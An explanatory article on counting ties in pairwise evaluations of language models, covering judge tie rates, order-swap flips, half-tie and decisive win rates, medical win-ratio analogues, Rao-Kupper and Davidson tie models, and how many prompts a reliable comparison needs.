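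People also agree less about ties than about winners. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, two people gave the same verdict about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% of the time without them, according to *MindTailor* (2026). That paper, which tests a system for emotional support, reports a similar pattern for three language models used as judges. Pairs of them agreed on 66–76% of verdicts with ties and 82–91% without. Some of the difference arises because it is harder to match on three options than on two, but it also means that many of one judge's ties are another judge's wins. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), a test of how well models judge web pages, every automatic judge agreed with people more often once the researchers removed the cases that people had called ties.

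### Why judging models record ties

When the judge is a language model, the share of ties can depend more on the instructions than on the answers. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) asked 12 open-weight models to compare 13,952 pairs of arguments on debate topics. They used three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt gave the judge only the question and the two arguments. The few-shot prompt added three worked examples, one of them a tie. The chain-of-thought prompt listed criteria and told the judge to think step by step.

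The table shows how often four of the models called a tie on which argument was more logical. Human annotators did so for 14.4% of the same pairs.

| Judge | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| Llama-8B | 21.8% | 2.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama-70B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.9% | 20.2% | 7.3% |

Mistral-7B's tie rate ranged from 1% to 92% on the same pairs of arguments, depending on the prompt. Few-shot examples stopped it from calling ties but didn't make it a good judge, because it then chose the second argument in 94.6% of cases. The larger models generally called fewer ties, but their rates also changed with the prompt, and in the opposite direction, with examples making Qwen2.5-72B call more ties. These models are all fairly old. Newer judges may be steadier, but nobody should assume so without checking, which only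 requires running the same pairs under a second set of instructions.

The number of ties also depends on how the judge is asked to compare answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested two methods on the same 7,000 pairs of answers. When the judge scored each answer separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied because the scores were so coarse. When it compared the answers directly, only 3.9% tied, and its effective rate of picking the better answer rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Guessing on the former ties would not have raised that rate, so the judge could detect a difference in most of the pairs it had tied.

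Some judges miss real differences even in a direct comparison. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) gave models pairs of search results in which one was known to be more relevant. The models called a tie on 24% to more than 45% of the pairs, more often when the two results were closer in relevance. But when they did choose, even the weakest judge picked the better result more than 85% of the time.

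This pattern makes a judge look reliable while distorting the decisive win rate. In the thousand-prompt example, suppose the judge also calls a tie on 100 of the 300 contested prompts because the difference is subtle. Suppose too that the new version should have won 60 of those and the old version 40. The judge then records 180 wins, 20 losses and 800 ties. The decisive win rate is 90%, ten points above the true figure for contested prompts, because the ties exclude the closest contests. The half-tie win rate is 58%, only one point lower than before.

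### When the verdict changes with the order of the answers

Researchers record many ties in automatic comparisons that the judge never declared. Language models often favour the first answer they see, or the second, so careful researchers have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. If the verdict flips, researchers usually record a tie. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, describes this as the MT-Bench rule, along with a more lenient version that counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win.

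Judges often change their verdicts when the two answers swap places. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judging models on answers that contained advertising and found that, on average, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent after a swap. Even the most stable judge was inconsistent on 24.4%. In the image study, one judge, qwen3.5, reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap, but on only 10.5% when asked again with the images in the same order. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the reversals.

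With a judge like that, the ceiling from the previous section applies even if no prompt is saturated. If 60.9% of pairs count as ties, a version that gave the better response in every comparison still couldn't have a half-tie win rate above about 70%.

Not counting a flipped verdict as a win is sensible, because it contains almost no information about which answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers with a known correct choice. The judges' first verdicts were right 60–69% of the time when they stayed the same after the swap, but only 47–51% of the time, no better than chance, when they flipped.

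But the same result shows why a flip is poor evidence of a saturated prompt. In every JudgeBench pair, one answer is better than the other, so the judge flipped on contested prompts where it couldn't identify the better answer.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) looked more closely at what these ties consist of. The researchers had judges compare each pair four times, using two differently worded prompts and both orders, and examined the cases that split two to two. A split can arise because the judge chose the same position all four times. It can also arise because the judge followed the first position under one wording and the second position under the other. If order had no influence, these two patterns should be about equally common. For one judge, Qwen, the first pattern occurred 909 times and the second 19 times. (The first answer always had the label "A", so the judge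 may have favoured the letter rather than the position.)

Flips and explicit ties should therefore have separate columns in the results, as should "both are bad" verdicts. The judging program already has both verdicts for every pair, so this requires no further comparisons. If most ties turn out to be flips, a better judge may find winners among them, but it would mostly confirm the ties on prompts that both versions handle well.

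## How should ties be counted?

An analyst who wants a single number has to decide how to count ties. The table applies five common rules to the thousand-prompt example, in which the new version had 240 wins, 700 ties and 60 losses.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over all comparisons | 240 / 1,000 | 24% | How often the judge prefers the new version |
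| Half-tie win rate | (240 + 350) / 1,000 | 59% | The new version's chance of winning if a coin toss settles each tie |
| Decisive win rate | 240 / 300 | 80% | How often the new version wins when the judge has a preference |
| Net wins | (240 − 60) / 1,000 | 18 points | How many more prompts the new version wins than loses, per hundred |
| Win-to-loss ratio | 240 / 60 | 4 | How many prompts the new version wins for each one it loses |

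The last two rows restate earlier ones. Net wins are twice the amount by which the half-tie rate exceeds 50%, and the win-to-loss ratio is the decisive win rate expressed as odds.

The half-tie and decisive rates always put the same version ahead, because each is above 50% whenever wins outnumber losses, but the size of the lead can depend heavily on which rate is used. With more than two models, the order can change too, though the changes may be small. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) tested the effect of removing ties from four sets of comparisons. The rankings stayed the same on three of them, including one from Chatbot Arena. On the fourth, which covers 45 models, two pairs of models swapped places.

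### Counting only wins

The strictest rule gives credit only for wins. It suits a buyer who would have to pay to switch models, because a tie gives that buyer no reason to switch. OpenAI's definition of the win rate for GPT-4.5, read literally, follows this rule. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI agents that do research, also counts a tie as a win for neither side.

A win rate of 24% looks like a defeat because most readers take 50% to mean an even match. Under this rule, however, two equal models score 50% only if there are no ties. If 70% of prompts end in ties, equal models score 15% each. Saturated prompts therefore pull this win rate towards zero instead of towards 50%.

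In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, the rule does little harm because two agents tie only if their scores match to three decimal places. Ties occurred in 4 of 168 comparisons on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other. But the second benchmark's total leaves out a saturated task on which five entries scored 1.000. Including it would have added ten ties to the six from the other tasks.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a variant when a language model judges the answers. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the researchers discard the pair if the verdict changes. They divide wins by the number of remaining comparisons, including consistent ties. If 400 of the 700 ties in the example were flipped verdicts, the win rate would be 240 / 600, or 40%.

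### Splitting ties or dropping them

Arena normally splits each tie between the two models. LMArena's current leaderboard package, Arena-Rank, fits a Bradley-Terry model, so it still needs a rule like this. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, duplicates every vote and then counts half of the tied votes as wins for each model.

Benchmarks with automatic judges often count a tie as half a win. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds half a win to each model's total when two models tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) awards one point for a win and half a point for a tie when it ranks four ways of answering the same 200 questions.

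Counting each tie as half a win has several advantages. Two equal models score 50% however often they tie, and the two models' rates always add up to 100%. Every prompt counts, so if the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask, the result describes the users' whole experience. And if judges who see no difference would guess evenly, a forced-choice test would give the same win rate.

However, the rule gives the same half point whether two models are equally good at a hard task or the task was too easy to show a difference between them. If the developer adds another 1,000 saturated prompts to the example, the half-tie rate falls from 59% to 54.5%, although neither model has changed. Whoever chooses the prompts can therefore make the improvement look larger or smaller by changing the share of saturated prompts.

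The decisive win rate avoids this weakness. It is still 80% after the extra 1,000 ties. A developer who doesn't know what share of users' requests are easy may reasonably prefer a number that doesn't depend on that share. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems excludes ties from the win rates on its *Model Rankings* leaderboard.

But the earlier release with 8 wins, 2 losses and 990 ties has the same 80% win rate, and its users should expect to see only one difference in a hundred requests. Its rate is also much less certain because it comes from only ten decisive votes. With 100,000 prompts in the same proportions, the rate would be precise but would still leave out the 99% of prompts that tied.

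As a partial remedy, MPI-SWS publishes a second table with the number of decisive battles for each pair of models. Readers can see when a win rate is based on only ten votes, but they also need the number of ties to know whether those ten came from twelve comparisons or a thousand.

Reporting net wins per hundred prompts avoids both the 80% figure and the odd-looking 24%. In the example, the new version gave a better answer on 24 prompts in every hundred and a worse one on 6, for a net gain of 18. In the 990-tie example the net gain is 0.6, which shows how little has changed. Like the half-tie rate, though, net wins don't show how many losses there were. The release described earlier, with 590 wins and 410 losses, also has a net gain of 18, but a business that relies on the old version's behaviour would find it far more disruptive than a release with 6 losses per hundred.

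"Both are bad" votes need their own counting rule. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's data, records 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for either a loss or a "both are bad" vote. This coding makes a model's average score mix relative and absolute quality. In the older Arena log described earlier, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Two equal models with those proportions would each average 41.5%, and a reader who expected an even match to score 50% would think both were losing.

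### The same argument in medicine

Cardiologists have argued about this for more than a decade. A heart trial may record several kinds of event, such as deaths and hospital stays. The traditional analysis uses the time to a patient's first event of any kind, so a hospital stay can count as much as a death. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* describes the *win ratio*, an alternative from 2012 that ranks events by importance.

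*Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* describes the procedure that Pocock and colleagues proposed. The analyst compares every patient in the treatment group with every patient in the control group. The patient who went longer without dying of cardiovascular disease wins. If neither died of it while both were under observation, the patient who went longer before a hospital stay for heart failure wins. If neither comparison produces a winner, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the number of wins for the treatment divided by the number of losses, which leaves out ties.

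The *win odds* include them, by adding half the ties to each side:

win odds = (wins + ties/2) / (losses + ties/2).

The win odds are the half-tie win rate expressed as odds. In the thousand-prompt example, the win ratio is 4 and the win odds are 590 / 410, or 1.44.

*Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* calculated both measures for five trials in which 75% to 92% of comparisons between patients were ties. Usually, both patients in a tied pair had avoided death and a heart attack, much as two models both avoid failure on a saturated prompt. The table shows four of the five trials.

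| Trial | Follow-up | Ties | Win ratio | Win odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 30 days | 89.7% | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| TASTE | 1 year | 77.7% | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| DETO2X-AMI | 30 days | 91.9% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| DETO2X-AMI | 365 days | 79.5% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| VALIDATE | 30 days | 83.5% | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| VALIDATE | 180 days | 75.0% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| IAMI | 12 months | 88.0% | 1.40 | 1.04 |

IAMI tested flu vaccination after a heart attack. The results were about 7% wins, 5% losses and 88% ties, which give a win ratio of 1.40 and win odds of 1.04. The benefit looks substantial when measured by the win ratio and hardly noticeable when measured by the win odds, but the statistical evidence that the vaccine helped is equally strong for both (p = 0.04).

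The argument for the win ratio, which ignores ties, is that a treatment for rare events shouldn't look weak merely because most patients would have been fine without it. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, list ignoring ties among the measure's faults. Their objection matters to a patient deciding whether to accept treatment, who needs to know how often it changes the outcome. *Predicting Win‐Loss Probabilities for Composite Time‐to‐Event Outcomes* similarly cautions that wins and losses aren't the only possible results. A win ratio of 1.4 could mean 7% wins and 5% losses, or 56% wins and 40% losses.

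An obvious answer is to publish the proportions of wins, ties and losses. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* notes that the win ratio is the same whether it is calculated from numbers or proportions of wins and losses, and that proportions are more convenient to report. *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, which is generally favourable to the win ratio, also covers the *win difference*, the medical counterpart of net wins. A model developer could publish the proportions in one line, such as "24% wins, 70% ties and 6% losses", from which a reader can calculate every number in the first table.

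The trials also give some reason to doubt that a measure that ignores ties will carry over to a different test. Longer follow-up gave more patients time to have an event, which turned ties into wins and losses, just as harder prompts might. In all three trials with two follow-up periods, the win ratio moved closer to 1 as ties became fewer. These changes are small compared with the margins of error, so they may be due to chance. Still, new decisive comparisons may not split like the old ones. If a developer replaced the 700 saturated prompts with contested ones, the new version might win 60% of them instead of 80%.

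### Models with a probability for ties

All the rules so far deal with ties before or instead of fitting a statistical model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* calls splitting ties a heuristic and considers giving them their own probability more natural. Statisticians have had one way of doing this since 1967 and another since 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind both.

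We can write the Bradley-Terry model in terms of *strengths*. A model with score s has strength λ = e^s, and the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j).

Rao and Kupper started from the judge's perception. A judge perceives some difference between the two answers, partly real and partly noise, and votes only if that difference is larger than a threshold. Below the threshold, the judge records a tie. The formulas are

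P(i beats j) = λ_i / (λ_i + κλ_j)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)λ_iλ_j / [(λ_i + κλ_j)(λ_j + κλ_i)],

where κ is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. If κ is 1, there are no ties and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

Davidson started from a rule about choices. He wanted the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of the two strengths, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model but not in Rao and Kupper's. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, that is, the square root of their product. This gives

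P(i beats j) = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_iλ_j))

P(tie) = ν√(λ_iλ_j) / (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_iλ_j)).

A larger ν means more ties, and a ν of zero means none. (Chen, Yang and colleagues write 2ν where this version has ν, so their parameter is half as large for the same votes.)

Davidson's model is easy to fit to the thousand-prompt example. The new version won four times as often as it lost, so its strength is 4 if the old version's is 1. That is a gap of 241 Elo points, the same as for the decisive win rate. The square root of 4 × 1 is 2, so ties should be 2ν times as common as losses under the model. There were 700 ties and 60 losses, so 2ν = 700/60 ≈ 11.67 and ν ≈ 5.83.

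In Rao and Kupper's model, κ × λ_old / λ_new must be 760 / 240, or 3.17, because the new version won 240 prompts and failed to win 760. The old version won 60 and failed to win 940, so κ × λ_new / λ_old must be 940 / 60, or 15.67. Multiplying the two equations gives κ² = 49.6, so κ = 7.04. Dividing the second by the first gives a squared strength ratio of 4.95, so the strength ratio is 2.22, or a gap of 139 Elo points.

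Both models reproduce the 240 wins, 700 ties and 60 losses exactly, since each has two adjustable parameters and the three shares have to add up to 100%. So the votes from one pair can't show which model is right. In both models, most of the ties come from the tie parameter rather than from the closeness of the two versions. If the versions were equal, each model would predict ties on about 75% of prompts, only slightly more than the observed 70%.

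### Why the three scales don't match

The same votes can therefore produce an Elo gap of 63, 139 or 241 points. The next table adds three sets of votes. In the second row, 300 of the 1,000 prompts are saturated. In the third, 700 are saturated again, but judges guess on half of them instead of recording ties. The fourth row is the 990-tie example.

| Wins–ties–losses | Half-ties | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
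|---|---|---|---|
| 240–700–60 | 63 | 139 | 241 |
| 560–300–140 | 156 | 179 | 241 |
| 415–350–235 | 63 | 73 | 99 |
| 8–990–2 | 2 | 121 | 241 |

For a single pair, the strength gap in Davidson's model depends only on the decisive votes. Additional ties change ν but not the strengths, so the model has the same advantages and limitation as the decisive win rate. The 241-point gap alone doesn't distinguish the first release from the last.

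Rao and Kupper's gap is the average of the gaps from two extreme ways of counting ties. In the first row, the new version would be 200 points behind if every tie counted as a loss and 478 points ahead if every tie counted as a win, which averages to 139 points ahead. For a given ratio of wins to losses, this gap shrinks as ties become more common, but it never falls below half of Davidson's gap. At the first row's ratio, it would still be 121 points if 990 of every thousand comparisons were ties.

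The usual formula for converting Elo gaps to win rates also fails here. For a gap of 139 points, it gives 69%, which isn't the share of any group of votes in the example. The formula has no tie parameter, so predicting wins from Rao-Kupper ratings also requires κ. There is no fixed conversion between the Davidson and Rao-Kupper scales either. A gap of 241 Davidson points corresponds to 139 Rao-Kupper points in the first row and 179 in the second.

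### One tie parameter for every pair

On a leaderboard, two versions are one pair among thousands, and both tie models in their standard forms use a single tie parameter for all pairs. Suppose the votes on other pairs fix ν in Davidson's model at 1.08, the value at which equal models tie 35% of the time. The best-fitting gap for 240 wins, 700 ties and 60 losses is then about 97 points, instead of the 241 found when ν is fitted to this pair alone. With ν fixed, the best-fitting strengths are those that reproduce the pair's half-tie win rate of 59%. The surplus ties can't raise ν, so they pull the two ratings together.

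*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined how well a single tie threshold fits Arena's votes. A model with one threshold predicts the same tie rate for any two pairs with the same rating gap. Actual tie rates vary more than that. For example, versions of one model tie more often than unrelated models. The single-threshold model predicted wins reasonably well but ties less accurately. Ameli and colleagues' 2025 conference slides put its prediction error at 10–20%.

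Giving every pair its own threshold would fix the misfit but create another problem. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, and many of those pairs have few votes. Ameli and colleagues instead build the thresholds from a smaller set of numbers:

H = GΦᵀ + ΦGᵀ.

H is the table of thresholds for all pairs. The analyst uses the votes to estimate G, which contains a few numbers for each model. Φ contains fixed patterns that determine how those numbers combine. In the simplest case, each model has one number for its tendency to tie, Φ is constant, and a pair's threshold is proportional to the sum of its two models' numbers. Each further *factor* adds a number per model. With ten factors and a hundred models, the analyst estimates 1,000 numbers instead of a separate threshold for each of the 4,950 pairs.

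The factored model's predictions closely matched the observed shares of both wins and ties among the top 25 models. In the slides, the researchers conclude that including ties significantly improves predictions. The effect on rankings was small. Rank correlations across the 30 statistical models they compared were between 0.96 and 1, and the leaderboards differed mainly in the lower places. The statistical models fell into two main groups, separated by whether they included correlations between competitors, not by how they handled ties.

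Ameli and colleagues also report that Bradley-Terry models predict shares of wins that differ markedly from the observed ones, whether ties are counted as half-wins or left out. This is partly because the predicted and observed shares are defined differently. In the example, a Bradley-Terry model predicts that the new version will win 80% of decisive votes, and comparing this with its 24% share of all votes will always make the model look inaccurate. The factored model's better prediction of ties is a more convincing reason to use it.

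What counts as a tie also matters. According to the slides, over a third of Arena's votes are ties, which probably include "both are bad" votes. If so, a threshold fitted to all of them would count two useless answers as similar in quality.

### Can any of these models detect an easy prompt?

In the forms described so far, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models use only the total wins, ties and losses for each pair of models. The totals in the example came from 700 saturated prompts and 300 contested ones, but 1,000 prompts of equal difficulty, each with a 24% chance of a win, a 70% chance of a tie and a 6% chance of a loss, could have produced the same totals. The fitted strengths and tie parameters would then be identical. Giving each pair its own threshold doesn't help, because that threshold still applies to every prompt on which the two models were compared.

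We could tell the two situations apart by having the judge go back to the 700 tied prompts and pick a winner for each. If the prompts are saturated, the judge can only guess, and each version should win about half. If the ties hide slight preferences, the new version should win more than half. Each way of counting ties amounts to a different prediction about these results.

| Method | New version's share of the 700 tied prompts | New version's share of all 1,000 |
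|---|---|---|
| Half-ties | 50% | 59% |
| Rao-Kupper | 64% | 69% |
| Davidson | 80% | 80% |

The Rao-Kupper figures come from setting the threshold to zero, so that the judge votes on any perceived difference. The Davidson figures come from removing ties as an option and keeping the ratio of wins to losses at 4 to 1. In the thousand-prompt example, where every tie comes from a saturated prompt, only the half-tie prediction is right. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models extend the new version's advantage to the saturated prompts, where it has none.

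With real votes, the answer could be the opposite. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* compared ties from automatic judges with human opinion. Ties were appropriate on pairs where people didn't lean towards either answer, but on pairs with a moderate difference, where people agreed on the better answer, a tie meant that the judge had lost information. Counting a tie as half a point is fair for the first kind of pair but gives the better answer too low a score in the second. A developer can find out which kind is more common by asking careful judges to choose a winner in a random sample of ties, without showing them the first verdicts.

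Training experiments offer separate evidence for keeping ties in the data under their own label. Chen, Yang and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two with the closest quality scores as a near-tie. When they added such pairs to ordinary training, with one answer still marked as the winner, the trained models did worse at translation and summarisation. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used a Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula, the loss in quality disappeared. These results don't settle how much credit each side should get for a tie when calculating a win rate.

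A model needs information about the prompts to separate easy ones from hard ones. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict from a prompt how 130 models would compare on it. One version of the method uses the Rao-Kupper formula with a tie coefficient that changes from prompt to prompt. For the same two models, the coefficient could be high for a request for the capital of France and low for a request to debug a long program. This is the reverse of the factored approach, in which the threshold varies between pairs of models but not between prompts.

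A high coefficient could still mean that both models answered well or that both failed. Frick and colleagues therefore propose a second version with a separate probability for "both are bad". They imagine a third, bad competitor whose score is always zero, and set

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + λ_A + λ_B).

If both models have a score of 0 on a prompt, their strengths are 1 and the chance of a "both are bad" vote is one third. If both have a score of 3, their strengths are about 20 and the chance falls to 2.4%. Adding 3 to every score wouldn't change the predictions of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but here the scores also measure absolute quality. A high tie coefficient together with two high scores is therefore a reasonable sign of a saturated prompt, though not proof, because a prompt whose answers voters can't check may also produce many ties and few "both are bad" votes.

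## How many prompts does a reliable comparison need?

If the developer in the example drew another 1,000 prompts of the same kind, the new version's record would probably differ from 240 wins and 60 losses. Luck affects which prompts are sampled and how judges vote on the close ones. The developer needs to check whether luck alone could explain the result, however they count ties.

The standard check is the *sign test*. The analyst drops the ties and assumes the two versions are equally good (the *null hypothesis*). Each decisive vote is then like a fair coin toss. If coin tosses would rarely produce a split as uneven as the real one, luck is a poor explanation. The release with 8 wins, 2 losses and 990 ties fails this check, because ten tosses give a split at least as uneven as 8–2, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

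With at least 20 or so decisive votes, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

z = (W − L) / √(W + L),

where W is the number of wins and L the number of losses. The z-score is the lead divided by its *standard error*, the typical size of a lead that luck would produce. Two equal versions get a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers usually call a result beyond those limits *statistically significant*. For 240 wins and 60 losses, z is 180 / √300, or 10.4, which luck can't plausibly explain.

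### Two win rates, one z-score

The 80% decisive win rate and the 59% half-tie win rate are equally strong evidence against an even split. The decisive rate is 30 points above 50%, compared with 9 for the half-tie rate, but it is also less precise. It comes from only 300 votes, and its standard error under the null hypothesis is 2.89 points. The half-tie rate is an average of 1,000 scores, and the 700 ties among them all score exactly 1/2, so they add no variation. Its standard error is √300 / (2 × 1,000), or 0.866 points. Both rates are therefore 10.4 standard errors above 50% (30 / 2.89 and 9 / 0.866).

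For any set of votes on n prompts, the half-tie lead is (W − L) / 2n and its standard error is √(W + L) / 2n. Dividing the lead by its standard error cancels the 2n and leaves the sign test. Matsouaka and Coles (2020), in *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit*, prove the same result for medical trials that pair each treated patient with a similar patient in the control group. They also warn against calculating the standard error from the observed share of wins instead of the 50% that the null hypothesis assumes, because this leads to too many false alarms in small samples. Here, using the observed 80% would raise the z-score from 10.4 to 13.0.

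Another mistake is to treat the 59% as if it came from 590 wins and 410 losses, which makes the evidence look too weak. The standard error is then 1.58 points and z is only 5.7, because the calculation assumes that the 700 ties varied like coin tosses.

Since n cancels, a z-score doesn't measure how large a difference is. The University of Minnesota's *General Instructions*, a page for a statistics course, adds a million ties, cases where the treatment makes no difference, to a small set of results. The sign test's p-value, which is the chance of a split this uneven under the null hypothesis, remains 0.00046.

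### What saturated prompts cost

The next table compares four tests of the same two versions. In each one, the new version wins 80% of the contested prompts.

| 1,000 prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contested | 800 | 0 | 200 | 19.0 |
| 700 saturated, judges record ties | 240 | 700 | 60 | 10.4 |
| 700 saturated, judges guess on half of them | 415 | 350 | 235 | 7.1 |
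| 700 saturated, forced choice | 590 | 0 | 410 | 5.7 |

The 300 contested prompts would have given a z-score of 10.4 on their own. Adding 700 saturated prompts takes time and money, but if judges record them as ties, the evidence from the contested prompts does not change. If judges must pick a winner, their 700 guesses add noise but no information, and the z-score falls by almost half. Putter proved in 1955 that breaking ties at random makes the sign test less able to detect a real difference.

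The cost in prompts follows from the same formula. If a share s of n prompts is saturated and the new version wins a share p of the rest, its expected lead is n(1 − s)(2p − 1) votes, with or without forced choice. When judges record ties, there are n(1 − s) decisive votes, so

z = (2p − 1) × √(n(1 − s)).

Under forced choice there are n decisive votes, so

z = (2p − 1) × (1 − s) × √n.

To reach the z-score of a set in which every prompt is contested, the developer therefore needs 1/(1 − s) times as many prompts if ties are recorded and 1/(1 − s)² times as many if the choice is forced. When 70% of prompts are saturated (s = 0.7), these multiples are 3.3 and 11.

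The table below gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of a significant result. This requires an expected z-score of about 2.8, so that a moderately unlucky sample still exceeds the significance threshold of 1.96.

| Win rate on contested prompts | All contested | 70% saturated, ties recorded | 70% saturated, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22 | 73 | 242 |
| 60% | 196 | 653 | 2,178 |
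| 55% | 784 | 2,613 | 8,711 |

Detecting a large improvement takes relatively few prompts, even when many of them are saturated. A small improvement takes far more, since halving the lead on contested prompts quadruples the number required. The 229 decisive votes between yi-large and its preview version on Arena would be enough to detect a decisive win rate of about 59%, but probably not one of 55%.

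A developer has to estimate the share of ties before choosing the number of prompts. *The power of the sign test* (Nietert and Dooley, 2011) gives the same advice for clinical trials. A developer who runs 73 prompts and expects 30% to be contested will plan on about 22 decisive votes, but will get only about seven if the actual share is 10%. A small pilot test would reveal the lower share in time to add prompts.

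Forced choice can still be the better protocol if judges have slight preferences that they would otherwise record as ties. In the example, the new version would have to win about 61% of the 700 formerly tied prompts for forced choice to match the z-score of 10.4 from recording ties. The Rao-Kupper model predicted 64% and the Davidson model 80%, so if either were right, recording ties would discard evidence. But the z-score would also rise if the new version won those prompts because of bold text and headings.

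Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule for pass/fail tests in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*. The smallest gain their method can reliably detect is √(2dL/n), where d is the share of tasks on which two systems get different results and L (not the number of losses here) grows as the tolerated risk of error shrinks. If the better system wins a fixed proportion of those tasks, the number of tasks needed is proportional to 1/d, just as it is to 1/(1 − s) above.

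The formulas mainly concern AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a fixed set of tasks. Each reuse of the tasks gives the system another chance to keep a change that scored better by luck, so later changes need stronger evidence. Suppose a system tries one change per round and tolerates a 5% risk of keeping any false improvement. The formulas then require about three times as many tasks in the tenth round, after three accepted changes, as in the first. In 200-round experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none under the stricter rule. A developer who tests many candidate releases on the same prompts also risks accepting false improvements.

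### Why a result near 50% doesn't prove equality

Suppose the developer runs only 50 prompts and gets 9 wins, 35 ties and 6 losses. The half-tie win rate is 53% and z is 0.8, so the difference isn't significant, but this doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. The *95% confidence interval*, a range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with the votes, runs from about 45% to 61%. That range includes both 50% and 59%, the result for a release that wins four out of five contested prompts.

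To show that two versions are equivalent, the developer must first choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. For example, the developer might accept any half-tie rate between 48% and 52%, which means that wins and losses differ by at most four per hundred prompts. The test supports equivalence if the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. The developer must choose the margin before seeing the votes, because afterward they could always pick one just wide enough to pass.

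If the versions are equal and 30% of prompts produce a decisive vote, about 2,000 prompts give an 80% chance of passing this test. Under forced choice, the same chance requires about 6,600 prompts.

Saturated prompts can make such a test too easy to pass. If 95% of the prompts are saturated and the new version wins 80% of the others, its half-tie rate is 51.5%, well inside the margin. To protect users who mostly send contested prompts, the developer could also set a margin for the decisive win rate, such as 45–55%. Keeping the same chance of passing would then take about 1,050 decisive votes, which means 21,000 prompts if only 5% are contested.

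### How secure is first place?

A leaderboard sorted by rating puts one model first, however small its lead. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, which were GPT-4 snapshots from November 2023 and January 2024.

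In each of the two votes, the November snapshot lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The order of two versions can therefore depend on a couple of odd votes that involved only one of them.

| Source of human votes | Votes | Removals that change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
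| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because experts judged the answers and the 80 questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones. MT-Bench also covers only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

These figures describe the worst case. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other arenas, the leader never changed. In the thousand-prompt example, the old version would move ahead only if 181 of the new version's 240 wins were removed. If two votes can reverse the order of two models, it is sensible to conclude that they were practically level.

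Chatbot Arena gave models the same rank if their confidence intervals overlapped, but removing 29 votes was still enough to change which models shared first place. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that reveal little about the models.

Arena now gives each model a unique rank by score and also reports a *rank spread*, the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Suppose version A scores 1500 ± 6, version B 1495 ± 5 and a rival 1480 ± 4. A and B could each be first or second, so both have a spread of 1–2, while the rival can only be third.

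Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this doesn't show that they are equivalent. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If A led B by 9 points instead of 5, their intervals would still overlap, but the lead would be significant because the margin of error on the difference would be √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points, provided the two errors were independent. For two versions of one model, a confidence interval for the difference is more useful than two separate intervals.

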